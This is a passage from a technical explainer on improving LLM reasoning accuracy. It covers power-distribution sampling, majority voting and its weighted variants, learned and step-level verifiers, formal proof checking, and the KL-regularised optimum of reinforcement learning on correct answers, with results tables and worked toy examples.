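All of this describes the power distribution itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing samplers don't get close to it with a realistic amount of computation. They think the samplers work mainly because they search for probable text, not because they approximate the power distribution.

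In tests that ran Karan and Du's type of sampler for 400 rounds with different exponents, the sampler increasingly got stuck at one highly probable text as the exponent rose. The likelihood ratio dominated the proposal probabilities (the q terms) in the acceptance rule. With a high exponent, the sampler behaved almost like a hill climber, which keeps a change only if it improves the score.

Talwar and colleagues then tested Power-SMC, a 2026 sampler that extends many partial solutions in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler drops partial solutions with low weights and copies those with high ones. The test started with 64 partial solutions. Within 64 tokens, only about eight had significant weight, and by the end all the solutions descended from six distinct beginnings. The likelihood of the final solutions also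 barely changed when the exponent rose from 1.5 to 4, although a working sampler should produce more probable text at 4.

To test whether plain search would do as well, they built a simple alternative. It writes 16 solutions in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The table calls this best-of-N with resampling. Ordinary best-of-N waits until all solutions are complete and then picks the most probable one. The exponent was 4 throughout, and each cell gives the accuracy on MATH500 and then on GPQA Diamond, in percent:

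| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, path likelihood | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, length-normalised | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
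| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Model trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, best-of-N with resampling recovered between 80 and 100 percent of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling, which supports the view that the gain comes from search. On GPQA Diamond, the same method scored 1.7 to 2.9 points below low-temperature sampling for all three models, so searching for probable text isn't a safe default.

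The resampling matters for the base model. Picking the most probable finished solution did no better on MATH500 than sampling at low temperature, at 62.6 percent against 63.1. Ji and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the most probable of 32 solutions was right 68.4 percent of the time, against 69.0 percent for a single low-temperature solution. Selecting during generation evidently helps more than selecting at the end, perhaps because it can still change how a solution continues.

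The last row of the table reports a direct test of the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues trained a small add-on for each model so that its ordinary output would match the power distribution, raising the exponent in stages from 1.5 to 4. Training produces a model with explicit probabilities, so they could track its progress towards the target. The likelihood of its solutions rose with the exponent, as expected.

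The results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained further to follow instructions, reached the best scores in the table on both benchmarks. Phi-3.5-mini scored lower on MATH500 than it did with Power-SMC, and no higher on GPQA Diamond than it did with low temperature. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up producing very short responses, because short texts have higher path likelihoods. Getting closer to the power distribution ruined this model's output. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoid this problem because they don't reach the power distribution.

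This could also explain why Karan and Du's power samples for MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. The greater length surprised them because the power distribution favours short texts.

Talwar and colleagues show that Karan and Du's sampler gets stuck, but they compare accuracy only with Power-SMC, not with that sampler. They also cut solutions off at 1,564 tokens, about half of Karan and Du's limit.

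### Newer samplers

Other work from 2026 suggests that a better sampler can still improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues observe that most positions in a solution are poor places to begin a rewrite. If the first sentence of a proof sets up an induction, a rewrite from a random later position will almost always produce another proof by induction.

Their sampler prefers positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, meaning the model has suddenly become less certain about the next token. To test this preference, they rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The number of different final answers averaged 63 percent of the number of rewrites at positions with large jumps and 47 percent at positions with small jumps.

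With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this raised accuracy from 73.1 percent with random positions to 79.0 percent. The gain was 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 to 0.7 points for three other models. When Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N sampling at least as many tokens as their method used, their method scored higher than low-temperature best-of-N in five of six combinations of model and benchmark.

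This only partly counts against the claim that simple selection does just as well. The comparison used ordinary best-of-N, which picks among finished solutions, not the version with resampling that did best for Talwar and colleagues on mathematics. The new sampler also found more probable solutions than the old one, so either a better search or a closer match to the power distribution would explain its success equally well.

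Ji and colleagues designed their sampler mainly for speed. It estimates the factor ζ from eight trial continuations of each of eight candidates, then chooses among the candidates without any rounds of rewriting. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5 and scored 75.8 percent, one point more than Karan and Du's sampler. The speed may depend on the implementation, since the method took nearly twice as long as the other samplers when Zhou and colleagues programmed it themselves.

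Talwar and colleagues also question the estimate, because the trial continuations differ so much in likelihood that the most probable one dominates the average. The method therefore more or less picks the candidate with the most probable single continuation.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, moved the extra computation from inference to training. They had a model generate candidates for a sampler like Power-SMC, then trained it on the weighted results so that it would later need only one attempt. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by up to 23.0 points over the untrained model at the same temperature. The trained models had moved only part of the way to the target, however, so this result may not be as much better than that of Talwar and colleagues as it looks. Their token probabilities corresponded to exponents between 1.19 and 2.02, compared with a target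 of 4, and the training also pulled them towards the low-temperature distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues add that their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improves under many kinds of training, including training with rewards unrelated to correctness.

Talwar and colleagues also found an advantage for a lower exponent. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards an exponent of 1.5, it solved more MATH500 problems than the original model when both were given many attempts. Higher exponents reduced the number solved.

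All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the solutions were short. The best exponent and the benefit of sharpening could both be quite different for current models that write many thousands of tokens before answering.

Another approach, correctness-first decoding, sharpens only some of the tokens. Zenn and Geiping describe it as a 2026 proposal by Li and colleagues that builds on a link between low-probability tokens and gaps in a model's knowledge. At such points, it takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. This would prevent a slip such as 4032 for 47 × 86, where the right digit is more probable. It wouldn't help with Henry's bike ride, where the most probable first step is wrong.

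## How can a correct answer be chosen when likelihood does not identify it?

A user can sample several solutions to one problem, ignore their likelihoods, and take the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as self-consistency. The user can also use a verifier, a program or trained model that scores whether a step or solution is correct. Self-consistency requires only the model itself, but with enough samples it returns the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. A user with a verifier can reject that answer, though most verifiers also make mistakes.

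### What a vote estimates

A sampled path ends in answer a with probability p(a | x), so the share of samples that end in a equals that probability on average. Finding this share doesn't require listing the paths or computing their likelihoods. In the duck problem, about 60 of 100 samples end in 18 and about 40 in 26. Each of the three paths to 18 is only half as common as the single path to 26, but the vote counts all three toward the same answer.

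Wang and colleagues drew 40 solutions per question from PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7. (Below a temperature of 1, the vote estimates answer probabilities under the adjusted distribution, not the original one.) They also tried weighting each vote by the likelihood of its path. These are their 2022 results on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% |
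| Vote weighted by length-normalised likelihood | 74.1% |
| Vote weighted by path likelihood | 59.9% |
| Answer with the highest average length-normalised likelihood | 22.1% |

The last method divides each answer's total weight by its number of votes, so an answer's frequency no longer affects its score. An answer that appears once in 40 samples can be chosen because its one path happens to have predictable wording.

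Length-normalised weights made almost no difference because they were nearly the same for every solution. Wang and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that the model couldn't distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions.

The gain from voting depended on how often the model was right to begin with, since a vote can only select an answer that appears in the samples. Voting raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 60.1 to 78.0 percent on GSM8K, and that of the much weaker UL2-20B from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. On a task that asked for the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero both with greedy decoding and with 40 votes.

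### Why weighting by likelihood backfires

Weighting votes by path likelihood sounds reasonable, but it counts each path's probability twice. A path turns up among the samples with probability p(r, a | x). If it then also gets p(r, a | x) as its weight, the average weight that one sample adds to answer a is

Σᵣ p(r, a | x) × p(r, a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x)²

In the duck problem, this gives

| Answer | Plain vote | Vote weighted by path likelihood |
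|---|---|---|
| 26 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.40² = 0.16 |
| 18 (right) | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12 |

More samples only make the weighted vote more certain to pick 26. Weighting sampled paths by their likelihood amounts to a vote among samples from the power distribution with an exponent of 2, because both give each path an expected weight proportional to its squared likelihood.

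Real solutions differ in likelihood far more than these four do. If one solution's log-probability is 10 higher than another's, its vote counts about 22,000 times as much. The most probable of the 40 samples can outvote the other 39 combined, which may be why the weighted vote scored closer to greedy decoding than to the plain vote.

With the Qwen3 models, Zenn and Geiping also found that weighting votes by likelihood mostly did worse than a plain vote. When they took a plain vote among samples from the power distribution, it mostly did better than ordinary voting on MATH500 but mostly worse on GPQA and MMLU.

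### Estimation error and model error

A vote can go wrong because there are too few samples or because the model's probabilities favour a wrong answer. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two mathematically. Let p be the probability of some answer, p̂ an estimate of it that is right on average, and c a number that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

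E[(p̂ − c)²] = E[(p̂ − p)²] + (p − c)²

where E is the average over all the samples one might draw. The first term on the right is the estimation error, and the second is the model error. For a vote among n samples, the estimation error is p(1 − p)/n. For the answer 18 in the duck problem, the numbers are

| Samples | Estimation error | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.16 |
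| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.16 |

More samples reduce only the estimation error, and they reduce it slowly, because cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many samples.

Zhou and colleagues try to speed this up by counting each distinct path once and weighting it by its likelihood:

p̂(a | x) = sum of p(r, a | x) over the distinct sampled paths that end in a

Suppose seven samples in the duck problem contain path A four times and each of the three other paths once. A plain vote picks 26 by four to three. The new estimate gives 0.40 to 26 and 0.60 to 18, which is exact because every path appears in the sample and repeats are not counted. The error falls exponentially with the number of samples, since a path with a likelihood of 0.20 has an 11 percent chance of still being missing after ten samples and a 1 percent chance after twenty.

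This works for a tree with four paths, but a model has vastly more. If a typical solution has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁷, a hundred samples will almost certainly be a hundred different paths. There are then no duplicates to remove, so the sum equals the total from weighting votes by path likelihood and has the same double counting. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exponential advantage disappears when an answer is too improbable for the number of samples.

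Their remedy is to discard improbable paths before adding up the rest. For each question, they fit a mixture of two distributions to the likelihoods of the sampled paths, one for the high values and one for the low, and remove the paths that more likely belong to the low one. These are the accuracies of InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, a small model trained for mathematics, with 64 samples per question on MATH and 128 on the other benchmarks:

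| Benchmark | Majority vote | Distinct paths after removal |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| MathOdyssey | 28.3% | 31.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| AIME | 9.4% | 9.7% |

With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the gains were at most 0.6 points. Without the removal step, the method matched the plain vote's best result on MATH with half as many samples, but needed just as many on MathOdyssey and OlympiadBench. Even this is better than PaLM-540B's result with votes weighted by path likelihood, and the formula alone doesn't explain the difference.

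### When wrong paths agree

If most of the model's probability is on a wrong answer, more votes make matters worse. In the version of the duck problem where the eggs for baking come from a shop, the right answer is 26, and it has a probability of only 0.40. This is how often a majority vote is right:

| Samples | Original duck problem | Eggs from a shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
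| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the problem about Henry's bike ride, the right answer also has a probability of 0.40, but the three wrong answers have 0.20 each, so with enough samples the vote is almost always right. The result depends on whether the wrong paths agree with each other, which is why Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct paths agree more often is important to the method.

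*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often the hypothesis fails on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

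Voting can raise average accuracy even though a single sample is more likely to be right on many questions, because the losses from voting are mostly small and some of the gains are large. If a model is right in 10 percent of its samples on a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 10 points. Voting can raise accuracy by up to 55 points on a question where the model is right in 45 percent of its samples and the wrong answers are scattered.

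Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Bahuguna tested a rule that stopped after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise used all 64. With this rule, Qwen's accuracy was 36.8 percent, practically the same as with 64 votes on every question. Even strong agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. In the group of questions with the most agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5 percent of the time and Llama's only 28.6 percent.

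The probability of the final answer token didn't help either. When a Qwen solution disagreed with the majority, its final option letter was typically over 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter. Like Wang and Zhou's margin, this ratio shows only that the answer follows easily from the reasoning before it.

Both models are small, and neither reasons at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether extended reasoning changes the picture, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. These models have a switch that turns extended reasoning on or off, so the same parameters produce both kinds of solution. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

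C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, and nₐ is the number of those that give the wrong answer a. If three of four wrong samples give 26 and one gives 40, C is 6/12, or 0.5.

| Benchmark and model | Extended reasoning off | Extended reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 |

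Extended reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and both models. A simple explanation would be that the reasoning models fail only on harder questions, where errors might coincide more often anyway. But C was also higher in nine out of nine comparisons restricted to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. (The tenth had too few such questions.)

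Extended reasoning harmed voting only slightly overall because it also makes errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. On MATH500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, for models with and without extended reasoning. Voting therefore remains useful for reasoning models, but agreement among their samples deserves less trust on questions that are hard for them.

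### Weighting votes by confidence

A different kind of weight might still improve the vote. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had the model judge each of its solutions. In their best version, they asked the model to rate a solution as 0 or 1 and used the probability of the token "1" as the confidence. They then rescaled these confidences and used them to weight the votes.

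Weighting votes toward right answers could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If there are only two possible answers and a model is right 60 percent of the time, an unweighted majority vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90 percent accuracy. If right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples would be enough.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models on four benchmarks. On average, weighted voting with ten answers was as accurate as plain voting with 18.6. When both methods used ten answers, weighted voting was 1.1 percent more accurate in relative terms, so weighting saves computation more than it improves accuracy.

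When answers to the same question are put to a vote, only the differences in confidence between them matter. Of the four kinds of confidence tested, the model's own statement of 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error but was the least useful for voting. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question only 52.2 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The probability of the token "1" did so 62.3 percent of the time, and length-normalised likelihood did so 59.0 percent of the time.

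Althoubi, however, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5 percent of questions, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. These results suggest that there is little to gain from weighting on current benchmarks, though they don't rule out gains as small as those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, who used many more questions. The meaning of a confidence score can also change with the type of reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, more probable final answers were more likely to be correct with extended reasoning off, but less likely to be correct with it on.

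Some newer confidence scores use the path as well as the answer. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cuts a finished solution off after each step and computes how probable its final answer would be at that point. A solution scores well if this answer is already probable during the reasoning, especially towards the end. On MMLU, this score ranked a right answer from Qwen2.5-7B above a wrong one 76 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for length-normalised likelihood. But those comparisons include pairs of answers to different questions, so the score may partly reflect which questions are easy.

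*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines cases where a method replaces the majority answer with another one, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. For three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, selection was limited by how often the correct answer was missing from the sampled answers. Weighting the sampled answers differently can't solve this, so a method has to change which solutions the model writes.

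### Choosing steps with a verifier

GRACE, the method of Khalifa and colleagues, does this by intervening after every step. It uses the rule given earlier for the next step s, written here without the question and the earlier steps:

p(s | correct) ∝ p(s) × p(correct | s)

The language model provides the first factor, and a second model, the discriminator, estimates the other. Suppose a model has written "She eats 3, so 13 are left" in the original duck problem. With invented numbers, the rule works like this:

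| Next step | Language model | Discriminator | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "13 × 2 = 26" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 21% |
| "She bakes with 4, so 9 are left" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 79% |

Training the discriminator takes three stages and no human judgements of individual steps:

1. Sample solutions from a language model and keep only those with a wrong final answer, since each must contain at least one mistake. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 100,000 such wrong solutions for each task.
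2. Line up each wrong solution with a correct reference solution, allowing for missing and extra steps. Compare the intermediate results until the first mismatch. This produces a pair of steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same correct beginning.
3. Train the discriminator to score the right step higher than the wrong one by at least a fixed margin.

When the language model solves a new problem, it samples several candidates for the next step. GRACE keeps the one with the highest value of

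(1 − β) × log p(s) + β × D(s)

where D is the discriminator's score and β sets its influence. The process repeats until the solution is complete. Accuracy rose with β up to a point and then fell, so the language model's own probability was still useful.

These are the results on GSM8K. FLAN-T5-Large, a small Google model, was trained further on the task, while LLaMA-7B was given only six worked examples. The votes and the solution verifier used 40 samples for FLAN-T5 and 20 for LLaMA.

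| Method | FLAN-T5-Large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9% | 12.9% |
| Steps chosen by likelihood alone | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Best solution according to a solution verifier | 20.5% | 9.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| GRACE | 34.3% | 16.2% |
| Majority vote among GRACE solutions | 36.3% | 30.9% |

For LLaMA-7B, GRACE alone did worse than a plain vote, but combining them gained ten points over voting alone. This suggests that they fix different problems. GRACE's discriminator makes correct solutions more common, and the vote then removes some of the remaining errors.

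The solution verifier did worse than greedy decoding with both models, although it had 20 or 40 solutions to choose from. Its training solutions were labelled by their final answer, and Khalifa and colleagues suspect that some of the positive examples reached the right answer through invalid steps. When they used only reference solutions as positive examples, the verifier improved but still did worse than voting.

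The discriminator's training method also has a large effect on accuracy. With FLAN-T5 on a separate set of GSM8K questions, GRACE scored 38.2 percent when the discriminator was trained on pairs and 16.8 percent when it was trained to label single steps as correct or incorrect. A model can get many such labels right by recognising easy questions, but this does not help it choose between two steps of the same solution. Pairs that share a question and the beginning of a solution remove this shortcut, which could explain the difference.

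### Verifiers that learn from answers or from steps

Solution verifiers can work well with enough training data. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models to write solutions to GSM8K problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to predict which ones reached the right answer. For a new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small.

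Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy with a verifier rose as they sampled more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. A larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that gets an excellent score. A small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model worked better than the reverse, which led them to suggest that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics.

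In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on individual steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, and a version of GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. A solution's score is the product of the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Path likelihood is also a product over the whole path, but its factors measure how predictable the text is.

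Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on labels for individual solution steps. Choosing the solution it scored highest, out of up to 1,860 per problem, gave the correct answer to 78.2 percent of the problems now known as MATH500. A verifier trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, and the step-trained verifier's lead grew with the number of solutions. The two training sets were quite different, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, and training on step labels again gave better results.

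They also tested the verifiers on recent exam questions that the models couldn't have seen, with 100 solutions each:

| Exam | Majority vote | Verifier trained on answers | Verifier trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The verifier trained on answers did worse than voting on three of the four exams. Each exam had fewer than 90 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Still, a verifier that works on familiar problems can do worse than no verifier on unfamiliar ones.

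A verifier doesn't always need special training. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), the 2023 model Falcon-40B checks its own steps for relevance, correct arithmetic and contradictions. The overall score combines these checks with length-normalised likelihood. With 40 solutions per GSM8K problem, a random one was right 29.2 percent of the time, the one with the highest length-normalised likelihood 40.5 percent, and the one with the highest overall score 45.9 percent. Likelihood alone thus gave 11.3 of the 16.7 points gained over random choice. On a task about tracking coin flips, likelihood alone was more accurate than the overall score, at 72.8 percent against 64.0.

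### Learned verifiers in 2026

A verifier can also weight the votes, and this avoids the double counting that ruined weighting by path likelihood. If each sampled path gets its probability of being correct as its weight, the average weight that one sample adds to answer a is

Σᵣ p(r, a | x) × p(correct | r, a, x) = p(a and correct | x)

A path's likelihood affects the choice only through how often the path is sampled. In the duck problem with eggs from a shop, suppose the verifier gives the right path a score of 0.9 and the three wrong ones 0.3. The right answer then gets 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the wrong one 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the right answer wins although it is sampled less often. If the verifier scored the wrong paths above 0.6, the wrong answer would still win.

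Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, extend GRACE's rule from single steps to whole paths. They point out that a correct step may lead nowhere. In the bike problem, the subtraction 60 − 20 = 40 is fine, but solutions that begin with it tend to end in a wrong answer. To sample whole paths on the condition that they are correct, the rule for the next step needs a third factor:

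p(step) × p(step is correct) × p(the rest will be correct)

They train a separate model to estimate the third factor. For each of many partial solutions, they sample ten continuations, and the training target is the share that reach the right answer.

The method samples a step from the language model and accepts it with a probability based on the last two factors. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with better scores. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a very small model, with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. The average covers five benchmarks.

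| Method | MATH500 | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 47.9% |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| Beam search on step scores | 77.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 46.0% |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 81.1% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 63.1% |

Beam search, which here keeps the partial solutions with the best verifier scores, was more accurate than a single sample in mathematics but less accurate on science and common-sense questions, where it generated over 30 times as many tokens on average. The step verifier was trained on competition mathematics, so its scores were probably less reliable on other subjects, and beam search always follows the highest score. In smaller tests on science questions and olympiad problems, a wider search lowered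 accuracy further. Random acceptance and a final vote make the method less dependent on any single score.

The new method compares less favourably with plain voting once we count the verifier's computation. It needed about 6.5 times as much computation as a vote among 25 samples, because the verifier is much larger than the model that writes the solutions. A fairer test would give plain voting about 160 samples to match that computation. The extra samples would probably help only a little, but we can't tell from the table how much of the new method's seven-point advantage would remain.

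### Proof checkers

All the verifiers above estimate correctness from examples, so a wrong solution can get a high score. A proof checker such as Lean instead takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If any step fails, it rejects the proof. The likelihood of the text and its resemblance to earlier proofs do not affect the result.

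This difference matters most when correct solutions are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a problem is correct, and a model makes 5,000 attempts. There is a over 99 percent chance that at least one is correct, and a proof checker will find it. A learned verifier that accepts every correct solution but also 1 percent of the wrong ones would accept about five correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, so a solution that passes has only a 9 percent chance of being right. More attempts can only help with a proof checker, but they can eventually hurt with a learned verifier, as Cobbe and colleagues found.

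The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 shows what such a check can add. The conjecture, long an open problem, implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026), an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that experts have since worked through it. Because of these checks, trust in the theorem doesn't depend on how probable the proof was under the model that wrote it.

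A proof checker can only test what someone has stated formally, and people still have to make sure that the formal theorem means what they intended. In the duck problem, Lean would accept a proof that (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 even if the four eggs for baking came from a shop and shouldn't be subtracted. Most GPQA questions about biology or chemistry have no formal version to check.

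## Does reinforcement learning on correct answers close the gap?

Voting and verifiers select among solutions that a model has already written. Reinforcement learning checks answers during training, so that the model writes solutions with right answers more often. This works well for final answers but does much less to separate valid reasoning paths from faulty ones. Researchers still disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities.

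### Two objectives

Next-token training maximises the expected log-likelihood of given text. Reinforcement learning on correct answers maximises the expected correctness of the model's own text:

- Next-token training: E[ln π(text)], averaged over texts from the training data
- Reinforcement learning: E[r(path)], averaged over paths that the model itself writes

Here π is the model's distribution over whole paths, including their final answers, and the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier duck problem, next-token training moves the probability of a right solution towards 0.70, its share in the training text. The second objective is equal to that probability, so training moves it towards 1. This method requires an answer key but no worked solutions.

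A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step goes like this:

1. The current model writes several solutions to a question, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, those two solutions score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58.
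4. The training procedure raises the probability of every token in the solutions with positive scores and lowers it in the others. A rule called clipping stops the push once a probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20 percent.

All tokens in a solution get the same score, including those of a faulty step that happened to lead to the right answer. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

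### The optimum with a penalty

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximise

E[r(path)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This KL divergence is an average over the model's own paths, so we can put both terms into one average:

E[r − β ln(π/π_base)] = −β × E[ln(π / (π_base × exp(r/β)))]

Let Z be the sum of π_base × exp(r/β) over all paths. Dividing by Z gives a probability distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

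β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the model we are training, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(path) = π_base(path) × exp(r(path)/β) / Z

Talwar and colleagues credit this result to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022).

With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is e², or about 7.39, for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A base model that is right 30 percent of the time then rises to

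0.30 × 7.39 / (0.30 × 7.39 + 0.70) ≈ 0.76

A weaker penalty allows a much larger change:

| Base model is right | Optimum with β = 0.5 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 76% | over 99.9% |

Training can also change which path is most probable. In the duck problem, at the optimum with β = 0.5, the probability of the wrong path falls from 0.40 to 0.08, and that of each of the three right paths rises from 0.20 to 0.31. On a question like this, training closes the gap between likelihood and a correct final answer.

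It doesn't close the gap between likelihood and valid reasoning. For any two paths with the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) cancels:

π*(path 1) / π*(path 2) = π_base(path 1) / π_base(path 2)

Suppose a base model solves the problem about Henry's bike ride with a valid path 20 percent of the time. Another 10 percent of the time it writes the meaningless calculation from earlier, which halves 60 and subtracts 5 to get 25.

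| Path | Base model | Optimum with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, answer 25 | 20% | 51% |
| Meaningless, answer 25 | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong answer | 70% | 24% |

The meaningless path becomes two and a half times as common, and it still accounts for a third of the right answers. Rewarding the final answer can't change this share on a single question. The share could fall in practice, because one network answers many questions, and a valid method works on more of them than a meaningless path does.

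### Log-likelihood as the reward

Talwar and colleagues put the base model's own log-likelihood in place of the correctness reward:

r(path) = β(α − 1) × ln π_base(path)

The factor exp(r/β) is then π_base^(α−1), so the optimum is proportional to π_base^α, which is the power distribution. Sampling from this distribution and training a model on this reward have the same target.

The two rewards have very different effects in the duck problem, where the most probable path is wrong, and in the bike problem, where it is right.

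| Chance of a right answer | Base model | Correctness reward, β = 0.5 | Log-likelihood reward, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks | 60% | 92% | 43% |
| Bike ride | 40% | 83% | 57% |

The log-likelihood reward raises the probability of the same path in both problems because it does not depend on which answer is right. Training without a correctness signal can therefore improve accuracy only where the base model already assigns higher probability to correct paths than to incorrect ones.

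That can still be enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning in a short run. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared their training towards the power distribution with GRPO, using the same starting model and number of steps. Their method scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500 and 4.0 points higher on GSM8K, without any answer key. They attribute the difference to groups in which all answers got the same reward, which give GRPO no training signal. This result isn't a reason to discard answer keys, because they tested only one implementation of GRPO at one small budget, and adding their method after GRPO improved the results further.

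### Does the training add ability or concentrate it?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after training. They used several open models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

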